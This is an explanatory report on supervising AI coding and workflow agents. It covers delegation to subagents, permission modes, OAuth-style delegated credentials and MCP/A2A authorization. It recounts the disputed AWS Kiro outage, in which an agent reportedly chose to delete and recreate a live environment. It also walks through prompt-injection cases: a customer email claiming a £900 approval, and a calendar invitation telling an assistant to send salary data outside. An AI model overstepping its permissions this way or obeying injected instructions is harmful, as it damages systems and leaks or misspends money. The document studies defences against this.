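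The interruption figures only partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in other cases because they had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions people stopped or missed. A developer who is watching can stop a long, misguided rewrite after a minute, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it.

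Claude Code can also stop by itself to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. Anthropic presents such pauses as an important kind of oversight. But auto mode, now the default, pushes Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so users may now see fewer pauses than the study recorded.

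Lee puts more weight on limiting what the agent can reach and checking what it produces. OpenAI's Codex and Google's coding agent Jules ran each task on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. Nobody has to approve each command, because the commands affect nothing outside the machine, and a user who dislikes the result can delete it and start again. Lee notes that such limits are easier to impose on agents than on employees. An employee needs access for everything she might do in a week, while a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

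Finished code can then go through the checks that companies already use for human programmers. Automated tests run first, then an experienced developer reviews the change. The company releases it to a small share of users before everyone else, and can restore the old version if something breaks. For the refund fix, a reviewer would read perhaps ten changed lines, the part that will affect customers, instead of approving 40 commands.

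This works only if somebody does the review. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported these results from January 2026. SonarSource sells a tool for checking code, so it has an interest in finding such a gap, and some of the developers who don't always check before committing may check later. But the survey suggests that people can neglect the final review as well as the prompts.

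Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. That advantage disappears when an agent acts directly on a live system.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters on 20 February that an AWS spokesperson had confirmed the outage but attributed it to user error.

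The newspaper relied mainly on unnamed employees. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report and Amazon's reply in detail. Amazon also published its own rebuttal.

| | Financial Times report | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
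| Extent | An interruption of 13 hours | A brief event that affected one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Approval | The engineer needed no second person's approval, which AWS would normally require | Kiro asks before any action by default |
| Second outage | Another incident involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who used them and gave them the same permissions. If the engineer's role allowed them to delete a live environment, Kiro could delete it too. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, which is right as far as the role's permissions are concerned. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

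The two explanations are compatible. An overly broad role makes destructive actions possible, but a person or an agent still has to choose one. An engineer who asks an agent to solve a problem may choose only the goal and leave the agent to choose the commands. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Excess permissions that an engineer would never have used can therefore become dangerous when an agent inherits them.

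Amazon's point about the default doesn't establish whether Kiro asked for approval on that occasion. The engineer may have turned the prompts off, or may have approved a request without realizing what it would do. Kiro's public documentation is also inconsistent about when the agent needs approval. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without approval at each step. Another page says that, by default, the agent needs approval before running any command that isn't on the user's trusted list. Neither page shows how Amazon had set up the tool internally in December.

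Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder found this hard to reconcile with the claim of a simple user error. But a company might well add peer review after a mistake made by hand, so these changes don't show that the agent was at fault. Whichever tool engineers use, their permissions no longer give them access to live systems without a second person's review.

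The dispute over a second outage was partly about what counts as AWS. Amazon first called the claim "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon faced similar questions in March about a separate series of incidents. According to press accounts that Fortune (2026) summarised, an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. It said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

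## Agents that delegate to subagents: Anthropic's research system and Claude Code

In Claude Code, a lead agent can split up a task, hand the parts to subagents with their own instructions and tools, and collect the results. Anthropic uses the same pattern in Research, a feature of its Claude chatbot that searches the web and a user's connected accounts and writes a report. Research mostly reads information, while a Claude Code subagent can change files, run commands and, if someone gives it a payment tool, send money.

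### One request through the research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the system handles a request. In one case, Anthropic asked the system to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

The lead agent first makes a plan, estimating how hard the question is, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. It saves the plan outside the conversation because the software truncates the conversation once it exceeds 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

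The lead agent then writes each subagent a brief, which should contain an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. In this case, one subagent might research the chip makers and another the software companies. The lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each can use three or more tools in parallel. Anthropic says that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

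Each subagent searches, judges what it finds, adjusts its next search and returns its findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it can start more subagents or change its strategy. When the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the sources, and the user receives the report with its citations. The citation step always comes last, as in a pipeline, but the lead agent decides how many rounds of research come before it.

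In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for a whole group of subagents to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a subagent that had misunderstood its task, the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

### The gain over a single agent

Anthropic tested a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. The single agent failed to answer a question about board members because it searched slowly, one step after another.

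Anthropic's account gives neither the test questions nor the two scores, so the share of good answers might have risen from 10% to 19%, or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for companies, repeats the 90.2% figure without naming the models or the test.

The system also used far more computation. Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems of several agents used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from reading more text rather than from better organisation.

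Anthropic largely accepts this, and says such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent can't always use four times as many tokens, because everything it reads has to fit into one context. Each subagent starts with a mostly empty context and returns only what it selects as important. Testing both systems with the same number of tokens would show how much dividing the work adds by itself.

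### How delegation went wrong

Early versions of the lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and others distracted each other with updates. Vague briefs also caused problems. When the lead agent wrote "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

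Anthropic mostly responded by changing the prompts. It told the lead agent to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. But small changes to the lead agent's prompt could unpredictably change what the subagents did, so the developers had to test the system as a whole.

The developers also had trouble finding the causes of failures. Users complained that the system missed obvious information, but until the developers added full traces, they couldn't tell whether an agent had searched badly, chosen poor sources or used a broken tool.

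Information can also get lost when a lead agent summarises what a subagent has already summarised, which Anthropic compares to the game of telephone. The company recommends that subagents save code, reports and charts in files and send the lead agent a reference to them.

### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic has since become more cautious about recommending these systems. Its *When to use multi-agent systems* advises that most teams don't need one. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports that, according to Anthropic, they use 3 to 10 times as many tokens. The comparison is probably with a single agent, in which case the range fits the earlier figures. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work, since the company had seen teams choose one because it sounded sophisticated.

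In 2025 Anthropic also considered most programming a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because programming offered less work that agents could do in parallel and agents weren't yet good at delegating in real time. By mid-2026, coding products were the main exception to Reid and colleagues' finding that deliberate coordination between agents was rare.

Claude Code also removes some of the limits that Research had. Its subagents normally run in the background while the main conversation continues, and the lead agent can send them corrections during the task. A subagent can start its own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally won't start another subagent when 20 are already running. The software enforces this limit, whereas Research relied on advice in its prompts. The limit doesn't apply in a mode called ultracode, and there is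 no limit on the total number of subagents in a session.

### How Claude Code divides the tools

A developer defines a subagent in a text file that contains its name, a description of when to use it and its instructions. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context. It receives a task message from the lead agent and usually the project's standing instructions, but not the conversation so far or the files the lead agent has read.

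By default, the subagent inherits most of the lead agent's tools. The developer can restrict these with an allowlist, which names the only tools the subagent may use, or a denylist, which names the tools it may not use. For example, a reviewer subagent whose allowlist contains only tools for reading and searching files has no tool for changing them.

These lists are easy to get wrong. A subagent without the two editing tools can still change files if it has Bash, the tool that runs commands. Claude Code also ignores misspelled field names without reporting an error, so if a developer misspells the name of the allowlist field, the subagent gets every tool it would have inherited without an allowlist.

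The developer can also give a subagent its own permission mode, but the mode of the main conversation often overrides it. The current documentation from Anthropic gives these rules:

| Mode of the main conversation | Mode of the subagent |
|---|---|
| Auto, accept edits or bypass permissions | The same mode, whatever the subagent's file specifies |
| Plan | Plan. If the file specifies "don't ask", Claude Code refuses actions it would otherwise ask about |
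| Manual or "don't ask" | The mode in the subagent's file, with exceptions. For example, a subagent can't switch itself to bypass permissions |

If the file specifies no mode, the subagent inherits the main conversation's.

Suppose a company sets a reviewer subagent to plan mode so that it only reads code. If a developer starts a session in auto mode, now the usual default, Claude Code ignores the reviewer's setting. A reviewer with an editing tool can then change most files in the project without approval. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) therefore advises developers to rely on the allowlist, which applies in every mode.

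Soldani also recommends leaving out Agent, the tool that starts subagents. A reviewer that has it could pass the work to a subagent with more tools. Claude Code lets developers limit the main agent to a list of subagents it may start, but it ignores such a list in a subagent's own file, so developers can only allow a subagent to delegate or prevent it from delegating.

### Paying without a payment tool

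A lead agent can have authority over a tool that is missing from its own allowlist, the list of tools it may use. For example, Claude Code lets a developer connect an outside service to one subagent and keep it out of the main conversation. Anthropic presents this partly as a way to keep the descriptions of the service's tools from filling up the lead agent's context.

The shop could use this feature for refunds by defining a payment subagent with access to the payment service and giving the lead agent no payment tool. When a customer asks for a refund on a £40 kettle, the lead agent calls the Agent tool with the message "Pay £40 to the card used for order 1182", and the subagent makes the payment.

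The lead agent is in Bob's position in Miller's example, and Claude Code's subagents are meant to comply. According to Anthropic, a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction and acts on them within its own permissions. The payment subagent also has little basis for objecting, because it hasn't read the customer's complaint and doesn't know whether the kettle was broken.

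Suppose another subagent reads the mail, and the customer has written that a manager approved £900. Claude Code scans each subagent's final report before the lead agent reads it and marks text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings. It also labels the report as the subagent's words, with a warning that any approval in it doesn't come from the user. But the scan doesn't check whether a claim is true or malicious. If the lead agent accepts the customer's claim and orders the payment, the payment subagent receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from the lead agent.

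Whether anything stops the payment then depends largely on the permission mode. If both agents are in Manual mode and no rule already allows the payment, the main session shows an approval request that names the subagent. The clerk can refuse that one call without stopping the subagent. An approval that lasts beyond the call applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. In bypass mode, the payment normally goes through at once.

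According to Anthropic, the classifier in auto mode checks the subagent at three stages. It reviews the task before the subagent starts, then any actions that auto mode's rules don't already approve or refuse, and finally the finished work and the report. It can block the £900 payment at either of the first two stages, but by the third the money has gone. If the classifier objects then, Claude Code still delivers the report to the lead agent, with a security warning at the top.

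For firmer control, the shop can add a deny rule that blocks the payment tool for the lead agent and every subagent, or one that stops the lead agent from using the payment subagent. To keep paying refunds, it can mark the payment tool as requiring a person, so that auto mode always asks the clerk, even if another rule allows the tool. A price check in the payment service or credentials that narrow at each step would also limit what the lead agent can cause.

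### What the person sees

In the main conversation, each delegation appears as a single line with the subagent's name and a short task description. The subagent's searches, commands and mistakes stay in its own context. The lead agent receives a report and tells the user what it considers relevant. When subagents delegate to further subagents, only the top subagent's report reaches the main conversation, so the user may read a summary of a summary.

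Claude Code lists the running subagents in a panel below the input box, and the user can open a subagent's transcript, send it a message or stop it. When a subagent finishes successfully, it disappears from the panel, and for 30 seconds a hint shows where to find its transcript. Claude Code also stores the transcripts in files, which it normally deletes after 30 days. Employers can export records of permission decisions and other events, and Soldani notes that these can be used to reconstruct everything that followed from one prompt.

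A user who has delegated a task to avoid reading 40 pages of test results is unlikely to open the transcript. An ordinary subagent also has no tool for asking the user questions. Unless an action requires approval, an uncertain subagent can only make an assumption or mention its doubt in its report to the lead agent, which may leave the doubt out of its answer.

### Does the lead agent's review count as oversight?

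A lead agent's review can't be oversight by itself, because oversight depends on responsible people and a lead agent isn't one. The review might still help people oversee the system.

Anthropic's guide compares a lead agent to the coordinator of a human team and says this arrangement creates a clear chain of responsibility. The user gives instructions in one place and gets one answer. The lead agent has the user's instructions, so it can detect that a subagent has researched the wrong year, and in Claude Code it can correct the subagent during the task. It can also read ten reports in the time a person needs for one. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends, among other uses, having a subagent with a fresh context review work. A reviewer that hasn't followed the reasoning behind a mistake may be less likely to accept it.

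The lead agent usually checks only a subagent's report of its work. If a subagent reports that the tests passed, the lead agent has to rerun them or read the transcript to know whether they did. It may not know which agent did the work, because a subagent can delegate too, and the lead agent then "remains unaware of further delegation", according to Anthropic's guide. The lead agent may also have caused a subagent's mistakes by writing a vague brief, which makes it a poor judge of the result.

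Lead agents and subagents also tend to make the same mistakes. Soldani points out that a reviewer that starts with a fresh context may still not be independent, since by default it runs on the same model and follows the same project instructions as the lead agent. Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. If the lead agent asks a fork to check its work, the fork has already seen the reasoning it's supposed to question.

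Research's early agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search results over better sources such as academic papers. The lead agent read the findings in every run, but Anthropic credits human testers with noticing the pattern. This one case doesn't show how often lead agents miss errors, but it does show that a system's own review can fail to correct a bias its agents share.

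Anthropic doesn't rely on the lead agent alone in Claude Code either, since auto mode adds a separate classifier. Alenezi wants policy checks outside the model for every action with external effects. These checks come before the action, whereas the lead agent often learns of a payment only from a subagent's report.

The lead agent's review is therefore easiest to justify when mistakes are easy to undo. A Research user can follow the citations and discard a bad report, so a lead agent that removes most of the errors makes her own check easier. With refunds, the review helps her only if it happens before the payment and she can still refuse the payment.

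## How permission to use tools is passed from a person to a chain of agents

An agent that works with an outside service, such as a customer database or a payment provider, needs a credential that the service accepts. The tool lists in Claude Code control what an agent can call inside one product, but the outside service receives only the credential and the request. As a shortcut, companies commonly let the agent use the login of the person it works for, or they give it a service account, which is a login for a program. With a service account, many employees use the agent through the same login.

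### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

An agent that uses a person's own login can do everything that person can do. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had this kind of access at Amazon. A service that receives requests through a shared login also has no way to distinguish the agent's requests from the person's.

A shared service account has a different weakness, because it can let people use an agent to get data they could not open themselves. The Hacker News published an example from Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring what agents can access. A company with about 1,000 employees gave its marketing team an agent for analysing customer behaviour, with broad access to company data so that it could serve people in several roles. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asked the agent why customers were leaving, and it returned sensitive details about specific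 customers. Nothing blocked the request because the agent's own permissions covered the data. Logs in such systems attribute the activity to the agent, so an investigator might not find the employee's name in them.

Wing doesn't name the company, so the story is an illustration rather than evidence of how often this happens. But the result follows from the arrangement. In Miller's terms, John has the authority to obtain the records without permission to read them.

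In an industry survey, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources.

### Norm Hardy's confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a user of the computer company Tymshare destroyed its billing records in about 1977 through a program that worked as its programmers intended.

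The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same folder. One user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that folder.

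The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging file and Tymshare's for the statistics. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using.

The obvious fixes had drawbacks. The compiler could have refused to write debugging information to the system folder, but some users might have had good reasons to put it there. It could have checked for the billing file's name and refused to write to it, but then programmers would have had to change the compiler whenever someone added another sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

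Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. She couldn't give the compiler a capability for the billing file, because she wouldn't have one.

Like the compiler, John's agent has broad access, granted by the company, but serves an employee who has much less. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents make the problem harder. A compiler follows fixed code, while a model's choices are probabilistic and depend on everything in its context. The authority may also pass through several agents and services, and prompt injection can let a stranger, rather than the user, make the harmful request.

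### A credential with two names

The proposed remedy is to record the person and the agent separately. According to Surapani and colleagues, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegation to agents should be authenticated, authorised and auditable, and that systems need to translate permissions stated in ordinary language into access settings that people can review.

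The remedy starts with giving each agent an identity separate from its user's login and from other agents' identities. An administrator can then suspend one agent without locking out an employee. Surapani and colleagues want the record for each identity to include the agent's operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, its scope and its period of validity. If a company approves an agent to read calendars and the agent later gains a payment tool, somebody should approve it again.

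The credential then has to show whom the agent is acting for. Many online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access to part of her account without sharing her password. An authorization server issues the app a token, a digital credential that usually has an expiry time and a list of permitted actions, or scopes. The service checks the token when the app makes a request.

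*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a way to trade one token for another. The new token can let an agent impersonate a person, in which case the service can't tell them apart. It can also show that the person has delegated to the agent, by naming the person as its subject and the agent in a separate field, "act" (for actor). John's token would have John as its subject and the marketing agent as its actor. The database could then require both of them to have access to a record, and refuse to show John the customers' details. The log could contain both names.

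When the agent passes the work on, the next token can name the new agent as the current actor and nest the earlier actor inside that entry. This gives auditors a history of the chain. But under the standard, a service may consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding on a request. A payment service therefore could not refuse a refund on the grounds that a suspicious agent had handled it two steps earlier. The authorization server would have had to refuse that agent while it was the current actor.

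*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's proposal for a new standard, notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token. Two companies might therefore both follow those specifications and still be unable to interpret each other's delegation chains.

Each further delegation may narrow what the next agent can do, but must not widen it:

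scope of the subagent ⊆ scope of the lead agent ⊆ rights of the person

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without test results, makes this a basic rule and also requires the chain to remain traceable. The standard from Jones and colleagues allows a narrower token but doesn't require one, so narrowing depends on the authorization server's policy. Macaroons and similar tokens build narrowing into the credential itself. Before passing the token on, a holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single recipient, which can only narrow the permission. This is close to Hardy's idea, because holders can't pass on more permission than they have.

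### A clerk with a $500 limit

Suppose the shop also has an American branch, where a clerk may refund up to $500 per order. A customer wants a refund for order 2207, an $85 toaster. At 2:00 p.m. the clerk asks the lead agent to handle the request and allows it to refund up to $100 on that order within ten minutes. The payment subagent receives only this permission.

| | Clerk | Lead agent | Payment subagent |
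|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The shop | The clerk | The clerk |
| Refund limit | $500 per order | $100 in total | $100 in total |
| Orders | Any | 2207 | 2207 |
| Valid until | She loses the role | 2:10 p.m. | 2:10 p.m. |
| Where the credential works | Payment service | Authorization server, for an exchange | Payment service |

The lead agent can't pay with its own token, because only the authorization server accepts it. The payment subagent presents that token to the server with a credential that proves the subagent's own identity. In return, it gets a new token that names the clerk as the subject, the subagent as the current actor and the lead agent as the earlier one. The authorization server needs to keep the original deadline, but the standard doesn't require this, so a carelessly configured server might give the subagent a new ten-minute limit at 2:08.

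If the shop has set everything up correctly, these requests have the following results:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2:04: subagent refunds $85 on order 2207 | Paid | The refund is within every limit |
| 2:05: subagent refunds another $40 on order 2207 | Refused | Only $15 of the $100 is left |
| 2:05: subagent refunds $60 on order 2208 | Refused | The permission covers only order 2207 |
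| 2:06: subagent refunds $300 on order 2207 | Refused | The clerk could pay this herself, but she delegated only $100 |
| 2:07: subagent requests a token for $200 | Refused | The token it presents allows only $100 |
| 2:08: mail subagent refunds $10 on order 2207 | Refused | The mail subagent has no payment token |
| 2:12: payment subagent refunds $10 on order 2207 | Refused | The permission has expired |

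If a customer falsely claims that a manager approved a $900 refund and the agents believe it, the payment service still rejects the refund. Together, the agents can refund at most $100, and only on one order. A price check inside the refund tool would also block the $900 refund, but unlike the narrow credential, it would not stop deceived agents from refunding every other order in the shop at full price.

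Ordinary tokens don't provide all of this. A typical OAuth scope is a short label such as "email.send", with no amount or order number. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry such details, but Surapani and colleagues note that services lack a shared vocabulary for them. The shop and its payment service would have to agree on one. The payment service must also keep a running total, because the extra $40 would go through if it compared each request with the $100 limit separately.

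If the clerk withdraws her permission at 2:03, the subagent's token may still work until it expires at 2:10, because cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens obtained from it. Some systems pass cancellations on, but their builders have to add that feature. Many tokens also work for anyone who copies them, although some require the holder to prove that it has a secret key. Making tokens expire after ten minutes limits the damage in both cases.

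### Checking every tool call

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether to authorize each tool call, not just grant permission once when a user connects an account. An agent chooses its calls as it works, so nobody can know at the start what it will do with a broad permission.

In one account, the chain has five layers of principals: the user, the organisation that operates the agent, the lead agent, its subagents and the tools. This use of "principal" is broader than usual because it includes agents and tools as well as the people they serve. Legitimate authority starts with the user, and the operator's policy can restrict it. Tools receive authorised requests but can also return untrusted text, such as the contents of an inbox.

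In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise her meetings for the week. The system lets the assistant read that week's calendar and nothing else. One invitation contains a request to send her salary information to an outside address. The assistant follows it and tries to look up her salary in the personnel data. The system refuses, because the user didn't delegate access to that data and the request came from untrusted text. The assistant then tries to send an email, and the system refuses again, because she didn't give the assistant permission to send anything. She can review the refusal afterwards and confirm it, approve the action once or narrow the scope.

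Neither refusal requires the system to recognise the invitation as malicious. That is an advantage over filters that look for suspicious text, since an attacker can keep rewording the message. However, the example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often a real system would refuse legitimate calls.

The result also depends on where the check happens. Software that coordinates the agents can track which documents influenced a call, but a subagent might reach the email service by a route that avoids this software. The email service can refuse any request it receives, but the request may show only a valid token and an outside recipient, so the service has to either allow this email or block all email to outsiders. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places and treat the model's training only as a supplement.

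A sequence of tool calls can be harmful even when each call is permitted. If an agent may read a confidential file and may send email, a check that considers each call separately would let it read the file and then email its contents. An assistant that combines someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may also infer relationships that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found only partial ways to limit such combined knowledge to what a task requires.

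They also examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform, using its documentation. Every call goes through Amazon's permission system, which can attribute it to the agent's role, but the record doesn't include the human the agent acts for. When one agent calls another, it uses the role's permissions rather than a narrowed version of what the user delegated, so the platform doesn't check calls against the limits of the user's task.

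### What the two protocols specify

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's software to servers that offer tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents give tasks to other agents, which may belong to other companies.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the MCP revision of 28 July, builds on OAuth. According to WorkOS (2026), a software vendor, that revision was still current in September. Suppose the payment service runs an MCP server that requires authorization. The agent's software first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call and indicates where to find its authorization server. The software then opens a browser window in which the clerk consents. After that, the software receives a token and attaches it to every further request.

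The token works for only one server. The payment server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. A malicious server that obtains a token for the shop's order records therefore can't use it to make a payment.

An agent can start with few permissions and request more during a task. When its token doesn't cover an action, the server should return an error that lists the missing scopes. The agent's software can then request a token that includes them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, the July revision clarified that the software should keep the scopes it requested earlier. This prevents the agent from losing permissions it still needs during a long task, but its token may become much broader than the current step requires.

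Authorization in MCP is optional, so a server that accepts every request still conforms to the protocol. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which offered tools without authentication. Some of those tools may be harmless, such as a search of public documents, so the figure doesn't show how many servers are dangerous. MCP's OAuth rules don't cover servers that communicate with the agent's software through a direct local connection, which take their credentials from the environment in which they run.

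In A2A, an agent can publish an Agent Card describing its identity, skills and security requirements, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The A2A specification requires the receiving server to authenticate every request, but lets builders decide how the calling agent obtains its credentials. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that version 1.0 also requires an authorization check on every operation. An agent that asks for a list of tasks sees only those it may access. If it tries to read or cancel a task, the server must check its access before revealing whether that task exists.

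Builders can sign an Agent Card so that others can verify where it came from. The Agentic AI Foundation warns against relying on unsigned cards because an attacker could publish a false one. A2A lets agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work, so even when a card is genuine, the calling agent may not know which tools the other agent used after a handoff.

If the shop's lead agent uses A2A to pass the refund to a payment company's agent, that company can verify which agent sent the request. But the builders still have to make sure that the clerk's identity and the $100 limit are sent with the task, and that the payment company's agent can't give a third agent more authority than it received. They also need a way to pass on cancellations and link the two companies' logs. MCP doesn't solve these problems, because its authorization rules cover only the step between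 the agent's software and the tool server.

Surapani and colleagues checked an invented workflow between two companies that use A2A against their seven security requirements, which include traceability, narrowing and revocation. They rated all seven as unmet. They had found no documented system of this kind, so the ratings concern what the protocols provide by default, and a careful builder could do better.

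### Valid credentials and wrong refunds

Suppose the customer lied and the toaster works. The payment subagent refunds $85 on order 2207 at 2:04. Every credential is genuine and the payment is within every limit, but the shop has paid a refund it didn't owe.

A credential showing that the clerk authorised the agent to make refunds of this kind doesn't show that this refund serves her purpose. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about digital signatures. Because the model decides how to turn a person's request into an action, a signature can prove that the person's key authorised the agent, but not that the person understood and intended that particular action.

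Tighter limits don't fully solve this. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo and sets a payment limit of $1,500. The cheapest flight costs $847. If the agent booked one for $1,400, it would disobey the user without exceeding the limit. A limit of $847 would prevent that, but to set it, the user would already have to know the fare she asked the agent to find.

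Rules about untrusted text also work less well for refunds than for the calendar assistant. Nothing in an invitation should cause the assistant to send an email, so the system can forbid emails prompted by invitations. But a refund normally starts with a customer's email, so a shop that blocked every payment prompted by one would block legitimate refunds too. The shop can use the email to identify the order and take the price from its own records, but those records don't show whether the toaster is broken. It can have the clerk examine the complaint, or it can trust the model's judgement and accept some wrong refunds. Examining every complaint about an $85 toaster may cost more than the wrong refunds.

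## Pipelines with a fixed order of steps: enterprise workflow agents

Because permissions alone can't prevent every wrong payment, a company can also use a pipeline to fix the order of the work and check it between steps. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* gives the example of one agent that extracts raw data, a second that cleans it and a third that saves it in a database. A pipeline can be faster and cheaper than a system with a delegating agent, because it doesn't need a model to coordinate the work. But it can't easily adapt to an unusual case or skip a stage that a case doesn't need.

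### An insurance claim in five stages

Suppose a household insurer uses a pipeline for small claims. On 3 June a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen, and she claims £1,840 for a new floor. She has to pay the first £250 of any claim herself (the excess), so the insurer owes her £1,590.

| Stage | Receives | Tools | Hands on | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Customer's email, photos and invoice | Read attachments | Claim number, policy number, incident date, amount, documents | A required field is empty |
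| 2. Cover | Everything from stage 1 | Look up policy | Whether the policy covers the damage, the excess and the limit | The policy was not in force on the incident date |
| 3. Assessment | Everything so far | Look up repair prices | Proposed payment and reasons | The payment exceeds the policy limit, or it exceeds £1,000 and a claims handler hasn't approved it |
| 4. Payment | Claim number and approved amount | Pay claim | Payment reference | The payment service rejects the amount or the account |
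| 5. Letter | Amount, reasons and payment reference | Send mail | Letter to the customer | The letter and the payment show different amounts |

Only the approval at stage 3 needs a person during a normal run. Ordinary code can do the other checks, and when one of them stops a run, the claim goes to a handler.

The stage 1 fields come from Reid and colleagues, who suggest them for a handoff between two claims agents. In their example of why such fields are useful, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain text for a trip to Sydney and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form, the empty airport field would have prompted the booking agent to stop and ask.

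Some stages don't need an agent. Ordinary code can pay an approved amount to the account on file, and if the insurer uses code for stage 4, no model has direct access to the payment tool. An agent loop is useful at the intake stage, which may have to search several attachments for the incident date.

### What the next stage can see

A field can be complete but wrong. Suppose the invoice gives the date of the burst pipe as 03/06/2026, meaning 3 June, and the intake agent reads it in the American order, as 6 March. The policy began on 1 May, so the cover agent correctly finds that no policy was in force on 6 March, and the run stops. A handler who sees only the fields will probably refuse a valid claim. If she also sees the invoice, she may notice the mistake.

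Reid and colleagues consulted companies about staged systems in which often only one agent is active at a time. They found that the next agent receives the full original context, sometimes with structured fields, and concluded that this leaves little room for miscommunication. With the full context, the cover agent in the insurer's pipeline could compare the date with the invoice. The finding comes from a selection of companies, so it doesn't show how common this practice is.

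Passing on everything also exposes every agent to whatever the customer wrote, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could mislead any of three models instead of just one. The insurer can reduce this risk by giving the documents only to the stages that judge the claim, and giving the stage that pays only the claim number and amount.

### Control before the first run

Companies often build such systems on commercial platforms. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, offers one called Breeze, where users fill in a template instead of writing code. According to HubSpot, only people with administrator rights or a special permission can create and customise agents in its agent builder. They then choose the agent's tools. HubSpot sorts these into tools that get data, generate text or take action, such as updating a customer's record or publishing content. Tools that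 take action may need a person's approval.

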